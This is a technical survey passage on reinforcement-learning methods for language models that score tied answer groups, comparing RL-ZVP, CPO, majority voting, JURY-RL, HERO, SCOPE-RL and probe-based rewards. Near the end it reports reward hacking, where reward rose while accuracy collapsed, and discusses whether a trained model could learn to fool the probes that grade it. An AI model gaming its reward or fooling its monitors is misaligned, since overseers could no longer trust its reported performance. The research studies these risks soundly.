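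In *Beyond Entropy*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the 20% rule on two Qwen models trained on the MATH dataset. They measured pass@16, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 16 attempts. The table averages their results over four mathematics benchmarks and three others covering science, general knowledge and logic. Its last two methods, RL-ZVP and CPO, are explained below.

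| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: math | Other | Qwen3-4B-Base: math | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.5 | 63.2 | 57.6 | 83.6 |
| GRPO, all tokens | 61.0 | 64.5 | 69.2 | 67.5 |
| GRPO, top 20% by entropy | 60.6 | 59.8 | 70.0 | 69.9 |
| RL-ZVP | 61.0 | 60.3 | 70.1 | 70.8 |
| CPO | 71.2 | 68.9 | 72.7 | 82.8 |

In mathematics, training on a fifth of the tokens worked about as well as training on all of them. On the other subjects, selecting tokens by entropy scored almost five points below GRPO with one model and more than two points above it with the other. A minority of tokens can therefore be enough, but these results don't suggest that choosing them by entropy reliably improves on GRPO.

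Researchers also disagree about whether to reward high-entropy (uncertain) tokens or low-entropy (confident) ones. In the same experiments, a method that rewards low entropy averaged 62.4 and 68.2 over all seven benchmarks, almost the same as GRPO's 62.5 and 68.5. A method that adds a bonus for high entropy averaged 59.5 and 66.4.

### How RL-ZVP scores a tied group

RL-ZVP, which Le and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, uses entropy to give tied groups an advantage other than zero. Groups with mixed scores get the usual GRPO advantages. In a tied group, token $t$ gets

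$$A_t=\begin{cases}\alpha H_t & \text{if every answer is correct,}\\[2pt] -\alpha\left(\max_k H_k-H_t\right) & \text{if every answer is wrong,}\end{cases}$$

where the maximum is the highest entropy in the same answer and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Suppose an answer has three tokens, the model had two options for each, and $\alpha=0.1$.

| Probability of the token written | Entropy | Advantage, all correct | Advantage, all wrong |
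|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | +0.069 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | +0.033 | −0.037 |
| 0.99 | 0.06 | +0.006 | −0.064 |

Le and colleagues give the most uncertain token the largest reward when the answer is correct and no penalty when it is wrong. They want to reinforce the choices that shape a successful argument rather than routine text, and to leave the model free to explore the same branching points again after a failure.

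However, the advantage has little effect on a near-certain token. If one parameter controls each choice, the update equals the advantage times $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. The updates for the wrong answer are 0, −0.0037 and −0.0006, so the token with the largest penalty moves less than the one with the middle penalty.

The average effect follows from the earlier calculation for a flat bonus and penalty. Entropy at a position depends only on the text before it, so in an all-correct group it acts as a fixed weight on that position's ordinary policy gradient. The weight is larger at uncertain positions, but it adds no information about which token is better there.

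The penalty is less neutral because it depends on the highest entropy in the answer, which may come later. Suppose a model will fail whichever of two equally likely tokens it writes. The first leads to text whose highest entropy is 3, and the second to text whose highest entropy is 1. With $\alpha=0.1$, the first token gets −0.231 and the second −0.031, so on average the model learns to prefer the second. This makes its text more predictable without improving its chance of success. It may also contribute to the steady fall in entropy that Le and colleagues observed during training and interpret as growing confidence.

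### The gains over GRPO

On the six mathematics benchmarks that Le and colleagues used to test filtering, RL-ZVP averaged 33.9% with Qwen3-1.7B, compared with 31.1% for GRPO, and 55.1% with Qwen3-8B, compared with 49.9%. The largest gain was 8.61 points, for the 8B model on OlympiadBench.

RL-ZVP also had higher averages than dynamic sampling and GRESO, even when these filters generated enough extra answers to make as many updates as RL-ZVP. When their budget was closer to RL-ZVP's, its lead with the 8B model grew to 19 points. But the filters then made only 32 updates, compared with 1,056 for RL-ZVP, so the larger lead is weak evidence of the value of tied groups.

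The size of RL-ZVP's gain over GRPO depended on the training data. When the models were trained on 20,000 problems sampled from another dataset, NuminaMath-CoT, RL-ZVP's average lead was 1.6 points at 1.7B and 3.2 at 8B, and its lead on OlympiadBench at 8B fell from 8.61 points to 1.2. In the main 8B experiment, GRPO's accuracy dropped sharply during the first 200 updates, when the model solved fewer than 5% of the problems in each batch. RL-ZVP avoided this drop, so some of its lead may come from a steadier start.

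The setting of $\alpha$ matters too. The next table gives the 1.7B model's average on three of the benchmarks.

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 46.8% |
| RL-ZVP, $\alpha=0.05$ | 46.8% |
| RL-ZVP, $\alpha=0.1$ | 49.9% |
| RL-ZVP, $\alpha=0.2$ | 48.2% |
| RL-ZVP, $\alpha=0.3$ | 45.8% |
| No all-wrong groups | 47.8% |
| No all-correct groups | 47.3% |
| Flat +1 or −1 instead of entropy | 46.9% |

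Halving or tripling $\alpha$ removed the whole gain, as did replacing entropy with a flat score. Le and colleagues take the second result as evidence that the entropy weights are essential. But the flat score also made the advantages much larger, since with $\alpha=0.1$ a token needs an entropy of 10 to match its +1. A flat score of about ±0.1 would have separated the effect of entropy weighting from that of advantage size.

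### Two reruns by competing teams

Lee and colleagues, who developed ZPPO, added RL-ZVP to a stronger version of GRPO that uses ZPPO's buffer of hard questions and normalizes advantages across the batch. The table covers their two smallest Qwen3.5 student models.

| Method | 0.8B: text | Images | Video | 2B: text | Images | Video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with buffer | 28.7 | 45.5 | 50.5 | 47.4 | 59.2 | 61.9 |
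| With RL-ZVP | 29.0 | 45.8 | 50.7 | 47.5 | 59.5 | 62.0 |
| With LENS | 29.3 | 46.1 | 50.9 | 47.7 | 59.8 | 62.2 |
| ZPPO | 33.1 | 50.3 | 52.9 | 50.4 | 62.0 | 63.2 |

RL-ZVP gained only 0.1 to 0.3 points. All six changes are positive, but they come from two trained models, so their agreement is weak evidence of a real effect. A shortage of tied groups probably doesn't explain the small gain, because the buffer keeps bringing back questions that the model fails. This baseline also shares several refinements with Le and colleagues' GRPO, including the absence of a KL penalty, so those are unlikely explanations too. The more likely reasons are the buffer, the normalization, the different models and data, or an $\alpha$ that didn't suit those models and data.

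Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on tied groups, discarding every group with mixed scores. The model averaged 62.3 before training, 61.3 after RL-ZVP and 64.5 after CPO, their own method. RL-ZVP left the mathematics scores almost unchanged, and most of the loss came from science and logic. This one-point drop is close to the variation between repeated GRPO runs in their experiments, so the test gives no sign of a benefit from RL-ZVP but doesn't establish harm.

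Their measure, pass@16, also misses some of what a model could gain from training on all-correct groups. A model that solves a problem in half its attempts already has a 99.998% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. Raising its success rate to 90% would barely change pass@16, though it would matter to anyone who asks for a single answer.

Both reruns come from teams promoting rival methods, who had little reason to find the best settings for RL-ZVP. Still, its gains did not transfer easily in either rerun. In Xu and colleagues' full training runs, which included mixed groups, RL-ZVP scored 1.9 points higher than GRPO on one model and 1.8 points lower on the other.

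### Why uncertainty is not correctness

Entropy is the same whichever token the model writes at a position. Suppose a model is evenly split between "sine" and "cosine", and would succeed 80% of the time after "cosine" but 20% after "sine". The credit is +0.3 for "cosine" and −0.3 for "sine", but the entropy is 0.69 for both. An even choice between "so" and "thus" also has an entropy of 0.69, even though it doesn't affect success.

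High entropy can mean that the model has two sound approaches to choose from or that it has none. When the answers in a group receive different scores, comparing them eventually separates the good choices from the bad ones. If all the answers receive the same score, that comparison isn't possible, and entropy can change only the size of each token's update.

LENS, another method for tied groups, penalizes a wrong answer more heavily the more confident the model was in it, as Lee and colleagues describe it. Wrong answers in the same group therefore get different scores. The idea is plausible because suppressing an answer that the model gives 30% of the time frees far more probability for other answers than suppressing one it gives 0.1% of the time. But confidence doesn't show where in an answer the mistake is, and the freed probability may go to another wrong answer. In Lee and colleagues'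 rerun, LENS gained 0.3 to 0.6 points over GRPO, about twice RL-ZVP's gain but far less than ZPPO's.

### Comparing probabilities with and without the answer

Xu and colleagues' Contrastive Policy Optimization (CPO) looks for a signal that does depend on correctness. Like self-distillation, it has the model score its own answer $y$ a second time with a reference answer $y^*$ in the prompt, and takes the difference for each token:

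$$\delta_t=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y^*,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

This score has a clear meaning if the probability in the numerator equals the token's frequency among successful attempts that share the same opening. Bayes' theorem then gives

$$\delta_t=\log V(s_{t+1})-\log V(s_t),$$

where $V$ is the chance of success. Hindsight credit assignment uses the same ratio without the logarithm. In the average-speed problem, the wrong division lowered the chance of success from 0.6 to 0.2, so its score would be −1.10. The correct addition raised it from 0.5 to 0.6 and would get +0.18.

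Because the score is logarithmic, a step that doubles the chance of success gets +0.69 whether the chance rises from 0.4 to 0.8 or from 0.001 to 0.002. The signal therefore stays large on problems that the model almost never solves, and these problems produce most of the all-wrong groups.

Showing a model the reference answer only approximates this ideal, and Xu and colleagues tested how closely on MATH-500. They found the first token in each answer whose probability fell by a given factor when the model saw the reference, then sampled 16 continuations from just after it. With a tenfold fall, about 48% of the continuations were correct, compared with 57% when the probability did not change. If the formula held exactly, the figure could not exceed 10%, because the token would have cut the chance of success to a tenth. Tokens that became more likely with the reference showed no gain in accuracy.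 A low score is therefore a weak sign that a token is harmful, and it greatly overstates the harm.

CPO multiplies the score $\delta_t$ by 0.025 and adds the result to the GRPO advantage, capped so that it cancels at most half of that advantage. In a tied group, the scaled score is the whole advantage. A token that becomes ten times less likely with the reference gets −0.058, and one that becomes twice as likely gets +0.017. Unlike RL-ZVP, CPO can reward a good step in a wrong answer and penalize a bad step in a correct one.

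Across all seven benchmarks, CPO beat GRPO by 7.7 points on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 8.5 on Qwen3-4B-Base. In three runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, CPO averaged 69.4 (standard deviation 0.8) and GRPO 62.4 (0.7), so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. On Qwen3-4B-Base, most of the lead came from benchmarks outside mathematics, where GRPO lost 16 points during training and CPO lost less than one. CPO takes about 20% longer to train than GRPO. It also has reference answers when it scores individual tokens, and RL-ZVP doesn't, so CPO's wins over RL-ZVP don't come from better use of the same information.

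Lee and colleagues tested two self-distillation methods that replaced the outcome reward with related scores, and both left text scores about three points below those of the untrained models. CPO may do better because it keeps the outcome reward in mixed groups. But CPO still gained 2.2 points in the test on tied groups, where it had only the token scores to learn from, so differences in models, data or signal strength may matter too.

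### Votes as rewards

RL-ZVP and LENS need a checker to establish that the answers are wrong, and CPO needs a reference answer. Majority voting needs neither. The trainer samples a group of responses, treats their most common final answer as correct, and gives a reward of 1 to each response with that answer and 0 to the others. GRPO then uses these rewards as usual.

Voting works when the model gives the right answer more often than any one wrong answer. Suppose the final answers in a group of eight are 12 four times, 15 three times and 9 once, and the right answer is 15. The responses that reached 12 get an advantage of +1, and the rest, including all three correct ones, get −1. Voting can be just as harmful when every answer is wrong, because it reinforces the most common mistake, whereas GRPO with a real checker would learn nothing from the group.

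Repeated updates make this worse. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time, the wrong answer wins the vote in 73% of groups of nine. Each win makes it more likely to win the next vote. Voting therefore tends to push the model toward whichever answer it already gives most often, right or wrong.

In *JURY-RL*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared voting with other rewards that need no labels. They trained three models on MATH and tested them on nine benchmarks in mathematics, programming and general skills.

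| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.0 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
| Known answers | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |
| Majority vote | 32.6 | 30.9 | 41.4 |
| Low entropy | 33.5 | 27.7 | 41.2 |
| Self-certainty | 29.8 | 28.4 | 41.0 |
| JURY-RL | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |

Voting achieved about three quarters of the gain from known answers on Qwen3-1.7B-Base and just over four fifths on the other two models. The shortfall was larger on hard problems. On AIME 2024, known answers raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 4.4% to 18.3%, while voting raised it only to 11.3%. Some models improve even with random rewards, so part of the gain from voting may not come from information in the votes.

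The two confidence rewards, low entropy and self-certainty, favor responses the model was sure of. With both, accuracy on held-out MATH problems rose at first and then collapsed. Under voting, Qwen3-1.7B soon gave only about one distinct answer per problem. The responses in nearly every group then get the same reward, so the model has no disagreement to learn from. A variant called CoReward takes the vote from a reworded version of the question. Chen and colleagues say this usually delays such failures without preventing them.

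### Checking the winner of the vote

JURY-RL uses the vote only to propose an answer. Software then tries to prove that answer correct in Lean, a language for writing proofs in which a computer can check every step. If the proof succeeds, responses with the winning answer get a reward of 1. Checking one answer per group takes much less computation than checking them all.

A proof can fail even when the answer is correct, for example because the search ran out of time or the translation into Lean failed. When a proof fails, JURY-RL uses a fallback called ResZero, which withholds the reward from the winning answer and scores the others by how often they agree with one another. In the group of eight above, each 15 gets about +0.086, the single 9 gets −0.248 and each 12 gets −0.003. GRPO's normalization turns these into advantages of about +0.84, −2.42 and −0.02.

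Chen and colleagues describe ResZero as a penalty on the unproven majority, but in this group it hardly affects the majority. It benefits the second most common answer, which may also be wrong. If five answers were 12 and the other three were 15, the raw rewards would differ by only 0.006, but normalization would turn them into advantages of −0.77 and +1.29. The minority would then get almost as much credit as if it had been proved right. If all eight answers agreed, every advantage would still be zero.

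Chen and colleagues also tried rewarding the majority answer whenever the proof failed. The average score on Qwen2.5-7B fell to 34.2, compared with 41.4 for plain voting, and they conclude that rewarding an unproven majority answer speeds up collapse. But by their own formula, this version rewards the majority answer whether or not the proof succeeds, just as plain voting does. The seven-point gap must come from variation between runs or from a difference in the code that the formula doesn't show. The gap also makes differences of one or two points between the other methods hard to trust.

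The collapsed run does illustrate how a shared mistake spreads. The model still solved 90.5% of the easy GSM8K problems, where the most common answer is usually right. On the harder AMC competition problems, its accuracy fell from 22.4% before training to 14.8%, and on AIME 2024 and 2025 it fell to zero.

The simplest way to avoid reinforcing an unproven answer is to give no reward when the proof fails. This method averaged 43.2 on Qwen2.5-7B, close to the 43.9 reached by both ResZero and rewards based on known answers. On the two smaller models, ResZero scored 1.9 and 1.2 points higher than this method. The proof check makes mistakes, mainly when the software translates a problem into Lean. About 15% of the answers it accepted were wrong, compared with 24% for a language model judge.

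## Reward models and internal features as substitute rewards

When a checker gives every answer in a group the same score, a trainer can rank the answers with a second scorer, such as a reward model, a count of partial successes, or a measurement of a neural network's internal features. The experiments with HERO and SCOPE-RL, described below, included training on groups with tied checker scores, but neither experiment measured the effect of those groups separately. The main experiment with internal features discarded tied groups.

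### What checkers miss

A group of answers that all score zero may still include correct ones, because a rule-based checker may reject a correct answer written in an unexpected form. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) tested several checkers on 750 answers to 250 mathematics problems chosen for being hard to check. In the table, recall is the share of correct answers a checker accepts, precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and the last column is the share of wrong answers it accepts.

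| Checker | Recall | Precision | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | 10.1% | 97.5% | 0.3% |
| Rule from the Math-Verify library | 38.6% | 96.1% | 1.6% |
| Math-Verify as adapted in the training toolkit verl | 68.4% | 100% | 0% |
| Language model trained to check answers | 49.5% | 89.3% | 6.3% |
| Reward model, accepting scores of 1 or more | 91.7% | 67.7% | 46.4% |
| Reward model, accepting scores of 7 or more | 62.4% | 78.5% | 18.1% |

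The reward model can accept nearly all the correct answers only if it also accepts almost half of the wrong ones. With the higher threshold, it accepts fewer correct answers than the best rule and many more wrong ones, so it would be a poor replacement for a good rule. Tao and colleagues' method, HERO, uses it only to rank answers that got the same verdict.

### How HERO scores a group

HERO first splits the answers to a prompt by the rule's verdict. Within each part, it rescales the reward-model scores $s_i$ to run from 0 to 1:

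$$u_i=\frac{s_i-\min s}{\max s-\min s}.$$

A rejected answer then gets the reward $-\alpha+2\alpha u_i$, and an accepted one gets $(1-\beta)+2\beta u_i$. With $\alpha=\beta=0.05$, which Tao and colleagues used for problems that are easy to check, rejected answers score between −0.05 and 0.05 and accepted ones between 0.95 and 1.05. A rejected answer therefore can't score higher than an accepted one, whatever score the reward model gives it.

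Suppose the rule rejects all four answers in a group.

| Reward-model score | Rescaled score $u_i$ | HERO's reward | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | −0.05 | −1.39 |
| 0 | 0.4 | −0.01 | −0.28 |
| 1 | 0.6 | +0.01 | +0.28 |
| 3 | 1 | +0.05 | +1.39 |

With the rule alone, all four advantages would be zero. HERO's rewards differ by at most 0.1, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which turns them into full-sized advantages. A different $\alpha$ would give the same advantages in this group, since $\alpha$ matters only when a group contains both verdicts.

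The last step gives each prompt a weight that depends on how much its reward-model scores vary:

$$w=w_{\min}+\frac{w_{\max}-w_{\min}}{1+e^{-k(\sigma-\bar\sigma)}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's original scores and $\bar\sigma$ is its running average. With $w_{\min}=0.5$, $w_{\max}=2$ and $k=5$, a prompt with average spread gets a weight of 1.25. If its spread is 0.5 above average, it gets 1.89, and if its spread is 0.5 below, 0.61. This restores some information that the rescaling removes, since scores of 1.00 and 1.01 would otherwise end up as far apart as scores of −2 and 3.

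Tao and colleagues' formula multiplies the rewards by this weight. But scaling every reward in a group scales the standard deviation by the same factor, so GRPO's normalization would cancel the weight. The weight can affect training only if the code applies it after normalizing or doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Tao and colleagues call this step "advantage reweighting", which suggests that the code applies the weight after normalizing.

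### Results on problems that are hard to check

Tao and colleagues ran three experiments, each training Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 problems after a short round of imitation. The first used problems that were easy for the rule to check, the second used problems that were hard for it to check, and the third used an equal mixture. For the hard-to-check tests, GPT-4o compared the model's answers with the known answers.

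| Training problems | Test problems | Reward model alone | Rule alone | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Easy to check | 56.4 | 58.3 | 62.0 |
| Easy to check | Hard to check | 54.6 | 57.1 | 66.3 |
| Hard to check | Easy to check | 55.1 | 47.4 | 56.8 |
| Hard to check | Hard to check | 53.7 | 54.2 | 56.5 |
| Mixed | Easy to check | 55.1 | 56.1 | 58.8 |
| Mixed | Hard to check | 54.0 | 58.9 | 64.1 |

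After training on easy-to-check problems, HERO scores 66.3 on hard-to-check tests, its best result, compared with 57.1 for the rule and 54.6 for the reward model. After training on hard-to-check problems, where the rule makes the most mistakes, HERO leads by only 2.3 points on the same tests.

A better checker also narrows HERO's lead. Tao and colleagues prompted a 7-billion-parameter language model to compare answers with the known ones. Training on its verdicts gave 62.5 in the setting where HERO reached 66.3. On a second model, OctoThinker-8B, HERO scored 32.6 in this setting, compared with 30.3 for the rule-based checker.

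Keeping the reward model within limits seems to matter. On HardVerify-Math, one of the two hard-to-check tests, HERO scored 73.2, while the best of three simple weighted averages of the rule's verdict and the reward model's score reached 61.4, about the same as the rule alone. Removing the prompt weights lowered HERO's score to 69.4. With a reward model ten times larger, HERO scored 71.4, so the extra size didn't clearly help.

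Tao and colleagues credit part of the gain to groups with identical verdicts, but they report no test that applies HERO to those groups alone. The closest evidence is that finer scores for wrong answers helped more than finer scores for correct ones. But wrong answers also occur in mixed groups, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of groups with identical verdicts.

They also checked how well the reward model ranks answers in groups that contain both right and wrong ones. In the median group, a correct answer had a 92% chance of scoring above a wrong one, but in about 14% of groups the ranking was close to random. The reward model needs this ability when a tied group contains correct answers that the rule rejected. When every answer is wrong, it instead has to tell nearly correct solutions from hopeless ones, which this check doesn't measure.

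The rule also can't correct the reward model's errors in an all-rejected group, because the ranking comes from the reward model alone. When Tao and colleagues trained with only the reward model on hard-to-check problems, the average reward rose from below 5 to above 40 while accuracy on MATH-500 fell almost to zero.

### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that if a reward model gives a language model's answers nearly equal scores, the training objective is almost flat, even if the scores rank every answer correctly. Training can then be slower than with a less accurate reward model whose scores vary more.

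A model with two possible answers shows why. Let $p$ be the probability of the right answer, and let $r_1$ and $r_0$ be the scores of the right and wrong ones. If one parameter controls the log-odds of the right answer, the gradient of the expected score is

$$p(1-p)(r_1-r_0).$$

Its size equals $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ times the standard deviation of the scores, so it can never exceed half of that standard deviation.

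Suppose one reward model always scores the right answer 0.51 and the wrong one 0.50. A second scores them 1 and 0, but reverses the scores on a fifth of prompts. When the policy gives the right answer with probability $p=0.5$, the gradient is 0.0025 with the first model and averages 0.15 with the second, so the less accurate model improves the policy 60 times faster at the start. But it also trains the policy toward the wrong answer on a fifth of prompts, so the accurate model would eventually produce a better policy.

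The spread of rewards depends on the language model as well as the reward model. A reward model might separate a strong model's good essays from its mediocre ones but give all of a weak model's essays similarly low scores. Razin and colleagues show that the same reward model can therefore work well for training one language model but lead to slow learning in another. Their experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters support the theory.

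A tied group is the extreme case because its scores have no variance. When the scores differ slightly, GRPO's rescaling prevents the slow learning that low variance causes, but it also amplifies the reward model's errors.

### Counting partial success

A trainer can measure partial success on some tasks without a learned model. If four programs fail a coding task but pass 0, 3, 3 and 7 of its ten unit tests, the share of tests passed distinguishes three levels of failure.

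Such a reward can also change which approach scores best. Suppose one approach solves the whole task 30% of the time and otherwise passes no tests, while another always passes half the tests and never solves the task. With a right-or-wrong reward, the first approach averages 0.3 and the second 0. If the reward is the share of tests passed, the first still averages 0.3, but the second averages 0.5. Scaling partial credit to at most 0.05, as HERO limits its reward-model scores, would restore the right order, with averages of 0.3 and 0.025.

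A reward for format, such as putting the final answer in a box, can break ties only until the model has learned the format, because after that every answer earns the reward. It also doesn't measure the quality of the reasoning.

In mathematics, the distance between a numerical answer and the correct one is often a misleading reward. If the answer is 5,040, a solution that leaves out the final doubling gives 2,520, while a blind guess of 5,000 is much closer. Distance is more useful when a nearly right answer has some value, as in estimating a physical quantity.

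### Credit for sub-questions, then for tidy solutions

Checking intermediate answers is a more careful way to measure partial success. In *SCOPE-RL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) use a teacher model to break each training problem into a chain of sub-questions with checkable answers. The student sees the sub-questions but not their answers.

The student first attempts the original problem eight times. If fewer than half of the attempts succeed, SCOPE-RL discards them and asks for eight new attempts at the version with sub-questions. Let $\Pi_i$ be 1 if the first $i$ sub-answers are all correct and 0 otherwise. With $m$ sub-questions, the reward is

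$$R=\frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Pi_i+\frac12\,\Pi_m\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{final answer correct}\}.$$

With four sub-questions, an attempt that gets the first two right and the third wrong earns 0.25, even if the fourth is right. An attempt with all four right earns 0.5, or 1 if the final answer is also correct. If the first sub-answer is wrong, the attempt earns nothing, even if the final answer is correct. This stops the student from earning credit for later answers it guessed.

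Two attempts that fail the whole problem can now get different rewards. But SCOPE-RL replaces the original failures rather than ranking them. It uses attempts at an easier prompt instead, as the hint methods do, and it also does this for mixed groups with a low success rate.

Liu and colleagues used 755 problems with exactly four sub-questions each to check whether the sub-answers measure useful progress. The more sub-questions the untrained model answered correctly before its first mistake, the more often it solved the main problem. This could be because some problems are easier than others, but the model also did better on the same problems with the sub-questions than without them, so the sub-questions seem to help.

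The second stage deals with correct answers to the original problems. A language model labels each step as useful, mechanical, redundant, a reversal or an error, and the reward for a solution with $N$ steps is

$$Q=S_u\prod_k(1-\lambda_k r_k)\cdot\frac{1}{1+a\ln(N+1)}.$$

Here $S_u$ is the share of useful steps, $r_k$ is the share in each of the other four categories, and the constants $\lambda_k$ and $a$ set the strength of the penalties. A wrong answer always gets zero, so the second stage can separate the answers in an all-correct group but not in an all-wrong one.

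Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 2,400 problems from each of two datasets. The table shows average accuracy on four science and mathematics benchmarks and average answer length.

| Method | DAPO-Math: accuracy | Tokens | Big-Math: accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 55.8% | 6,936 | 53.6% | 8,228 |
| First stage only | 65.9% | 6,948 | 62.4% | 6,245 |
| Both stages | 66.4% | 5,815 | 64.8% | 5,994 |

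The first stage produced most of the gain in accuracy. GRPO had the same number of optimizer updates but no teacher to break down the problems and no second set of attempts, so finer rewards aren't the only possible explanation. Accuracy also depended on when the sub-questions were used. On DAPO-Math, it was only 58.5% when Liu and colleagues used them for every problem, and 58.9% when they chose problems by fixed difficulty labels.

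During the first stage, a larger share of groups had nonzero advantages than under GRPO. This shows that the method reduces ties, but not how much of the ten-point gain comes from groups that were tied before.

The second stage mainly shortens the answers, but its formula can still reward some padding. With $\lambda_k=0.5$ and $a=0.1$ (values chosen for illustration), a solution with eight useful steps and two redundant ones scores 0.58, while one with 18 useful and two redundant steps scores 0.66. If the judge counted small pieces of one useful step separately, splitting the step would raise the score. The answers got shorter, which suggests that this didn't become a serious problem in these runs.

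### Reading a score from a network's activations

A score can also come from a network's internal activity. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations or a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier trained on these numbers while the network itself stays fixed. The simplest kind computes

$$P(\text{property}\mid h)=\sigma(w\cdot h+b),$$

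where $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ and $b$ are learned from labeled examples, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability. If a probe trained on true and false statements also works on new ones, the activations contain information about truth. Its success doesn't show that the network uses this information when it writes.

*Right Makes Might* (2026) cites earlier work in which a linear probe predicted reward nearly as well as a full reward model. Its own method, Hidden-Align, rewards correct answers for having similar hidden states at a particular position. In principle, this could give different rewards to the answers in an all-correct group, but an all-wrong group has no correct answers to compare.

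### Probes as rewards for correcting false claims

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-12B-IT to produce fewer hallucinations, or false factual claims, in long answers, using probes as the main source of reward. No simple program can check such claims, and checking them with a language model and web search is expensive.

The researchers, at the interpretability company Goodfire, paid that cost once, to collect training labels. Gemini 2.5 Pro checked nearly 5 million claims in Gemma's answers and found 23% of them unsupported. It also graded Gemma's attempts to correct or withdraw unsupported claims. The researchers then trained four probes on the original Gemma's activations. One finds the claims in a text, one estimates whether a claim is false, and the other two evaluate corrections and retractions. The probes are small networks with attention layers,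 which makes them more complex than the linear probe above.

During training, a frozen copy of the original Gemma reads the answers of a second copy, the student. When the probes give a claim at least a 70% chance of being false, the student receives the claim in a separate prompt. It then chooses whether to maintain, correct or retract the claim and writes a short passage doing so. The student writes 32 passages for each claim, which form the group for calculating advantages. The frozen copy reads each passage, and a probe on its activations supplies the main part of the reward.

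| Passage | Reward |
|---|---|
| Unreadable or badly formatted | −0.2 |
| Too vague, mentions the grading setup, or doesn't do what it was labeled as doing | 0 |
| Correction | Probe's estimate that it fixes the error, kept between 0.1 and 0.95 |
| Correction with too little detail | The same, but at most 0.65 |
| Retraction | Probe's estimate minus $\lambda$, kept between 0.1 and 0.95, then multiplied by 0.65 |

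The frozen Gemma also assesses readability and detail by answering written prompts. Because withdrawing a claim is easier than correcting it, $\lambda$ rises when more than 40% of the passages are retractions and falls when fewer are. If the probe's estimate is 0.8 and $\lambda$ is 0.1, a detailed correction receives a reward of 0.8 and a retraction receives 0.455.

The probe replaces the checker, but all the tokens in a passage share one reward, so the probe doesn't divide credit within the passage. Groups in which every advantage was zero didn't contribute to the updates, so the experiment doesn't show whether a probe can usefully rank answers that a checker scores equally.

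### How much the probes reduced hallucinations

The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original Gemma. Of those 58 points, 10 came from the trained student making fewer false claims by itself. Another 13 came from passages that corrected or withdrew false claims. The remaining 35 came from inserting the passages into the answer while the student was writing it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate.

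The system also used probes at answer time to flag suspect claims. The student wrote 32 possible passages for each flagged claim. The system then chose an action by majority vote and used the passage with the best probe score for that action. With the same monitoring and inserted passages, Gemma already hallucinated roughly 31% less before any reinforcement learning, so much of the headline result comes from using probes at answer time. Even in the full system, the probes caught only 56% of hallucinations, and 42% of those caught were not properly fixed or withdrawn.

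Prasad and colleagues spent about \$3,800 computing rewards with probes for the first 300 training steps, and they estimate that the original grader, Gemini with web search, would have cost about \$344,000. The probes also used information in Gemma's activations that its own ratings from 1 to 10 left out. When Gemma wrote 256 passages for each false claim, the passages chosen with the probes fixed or withdrew nearly 15 percentage points more of the claims than those chosen by its ratings.

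### Checks for gaming

The trained student didn't lower its count of false claims by making fewer claims overall. It made 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 for the original. With passages inserted, the number of claims per answer fell to 59.1. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, Gemini chose the student's in 50.9% of cases, so there was no obvious loss of quality. Scores on ten standard benchmarks barely changed, apart from a two-point drop on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

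Prasad and colleagues also checked whether training had distorted the activations that the reward probes rely on. The probes chose passages as well from the student's activations as from the original model's. During training, the probes read only the frozen copy, so the student could influence them only through the text it wrote. The researchers acknowledge that longer training might still teach the student to fool the probes.

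The final figures come from grading by Gemini, which is a stronger test than grading with the probes themselves. But Gemini also labeled the probes' training data, so if it regularly mislabeled a certain kind of claim, the probes could learn the same mistake and the evaluation wouldn't reveal it. Prasad and colleagues therefore checked some of the labels by hand.

A probe can also correct another reward. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, replace the reward $r$ with $r-\lambda s$, where $s(x,y)$ is a score for an unwanted trait from a probe or another internal feature. Suppose a cheerful answer has a reward of 2.0 and a trait score of 1.5, and a plain answer has 1.2 and 0.1. With $\lambda=1$, their rewards become 0.5 and 1.1, so training no longer favors the cheerful answer.

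Bhalla and colleagues added traits such as cheerfulness and overconfidence to 5% of a model's training data and found that a form of reward shaping substantially reduced most of them. They tested it on pairs of answers where the preferred one was already known, not on tied groups.

### Value-like signals inside models

A probe can also be used to estimate the model's chance of success partway through an answer, as critics and resampled continuations do. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained probes to predict from a hidden state whether an answer would turn out correct. They then removed the least important inputs and found that the probes stayed about as accurate with under 1% of the hidden state's coordinates. They call these coordinates value neurons, after brain cells that respond to expected reward.

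The probe's predictions were only moderately good before the model wrote anything. Given one question the model went on to solve and one it didn't, the probe ranked them correctly 67% of the time on average, compared with 62% for ranking by question length alone. At the end of the answer, the probe's figure was mostly above 80%.

Setting the top 1% of value neurons to zero in a single early layer cut accuracy on MATH-500 from 75.2% to an average of 20.3%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. Xu and colleagues describe this as preliminary evidence that the model needs value neurons to reason, because the selected neurons may overlap with ones that have unusually large activations. Removing those could damage the model whether or not they represent value.

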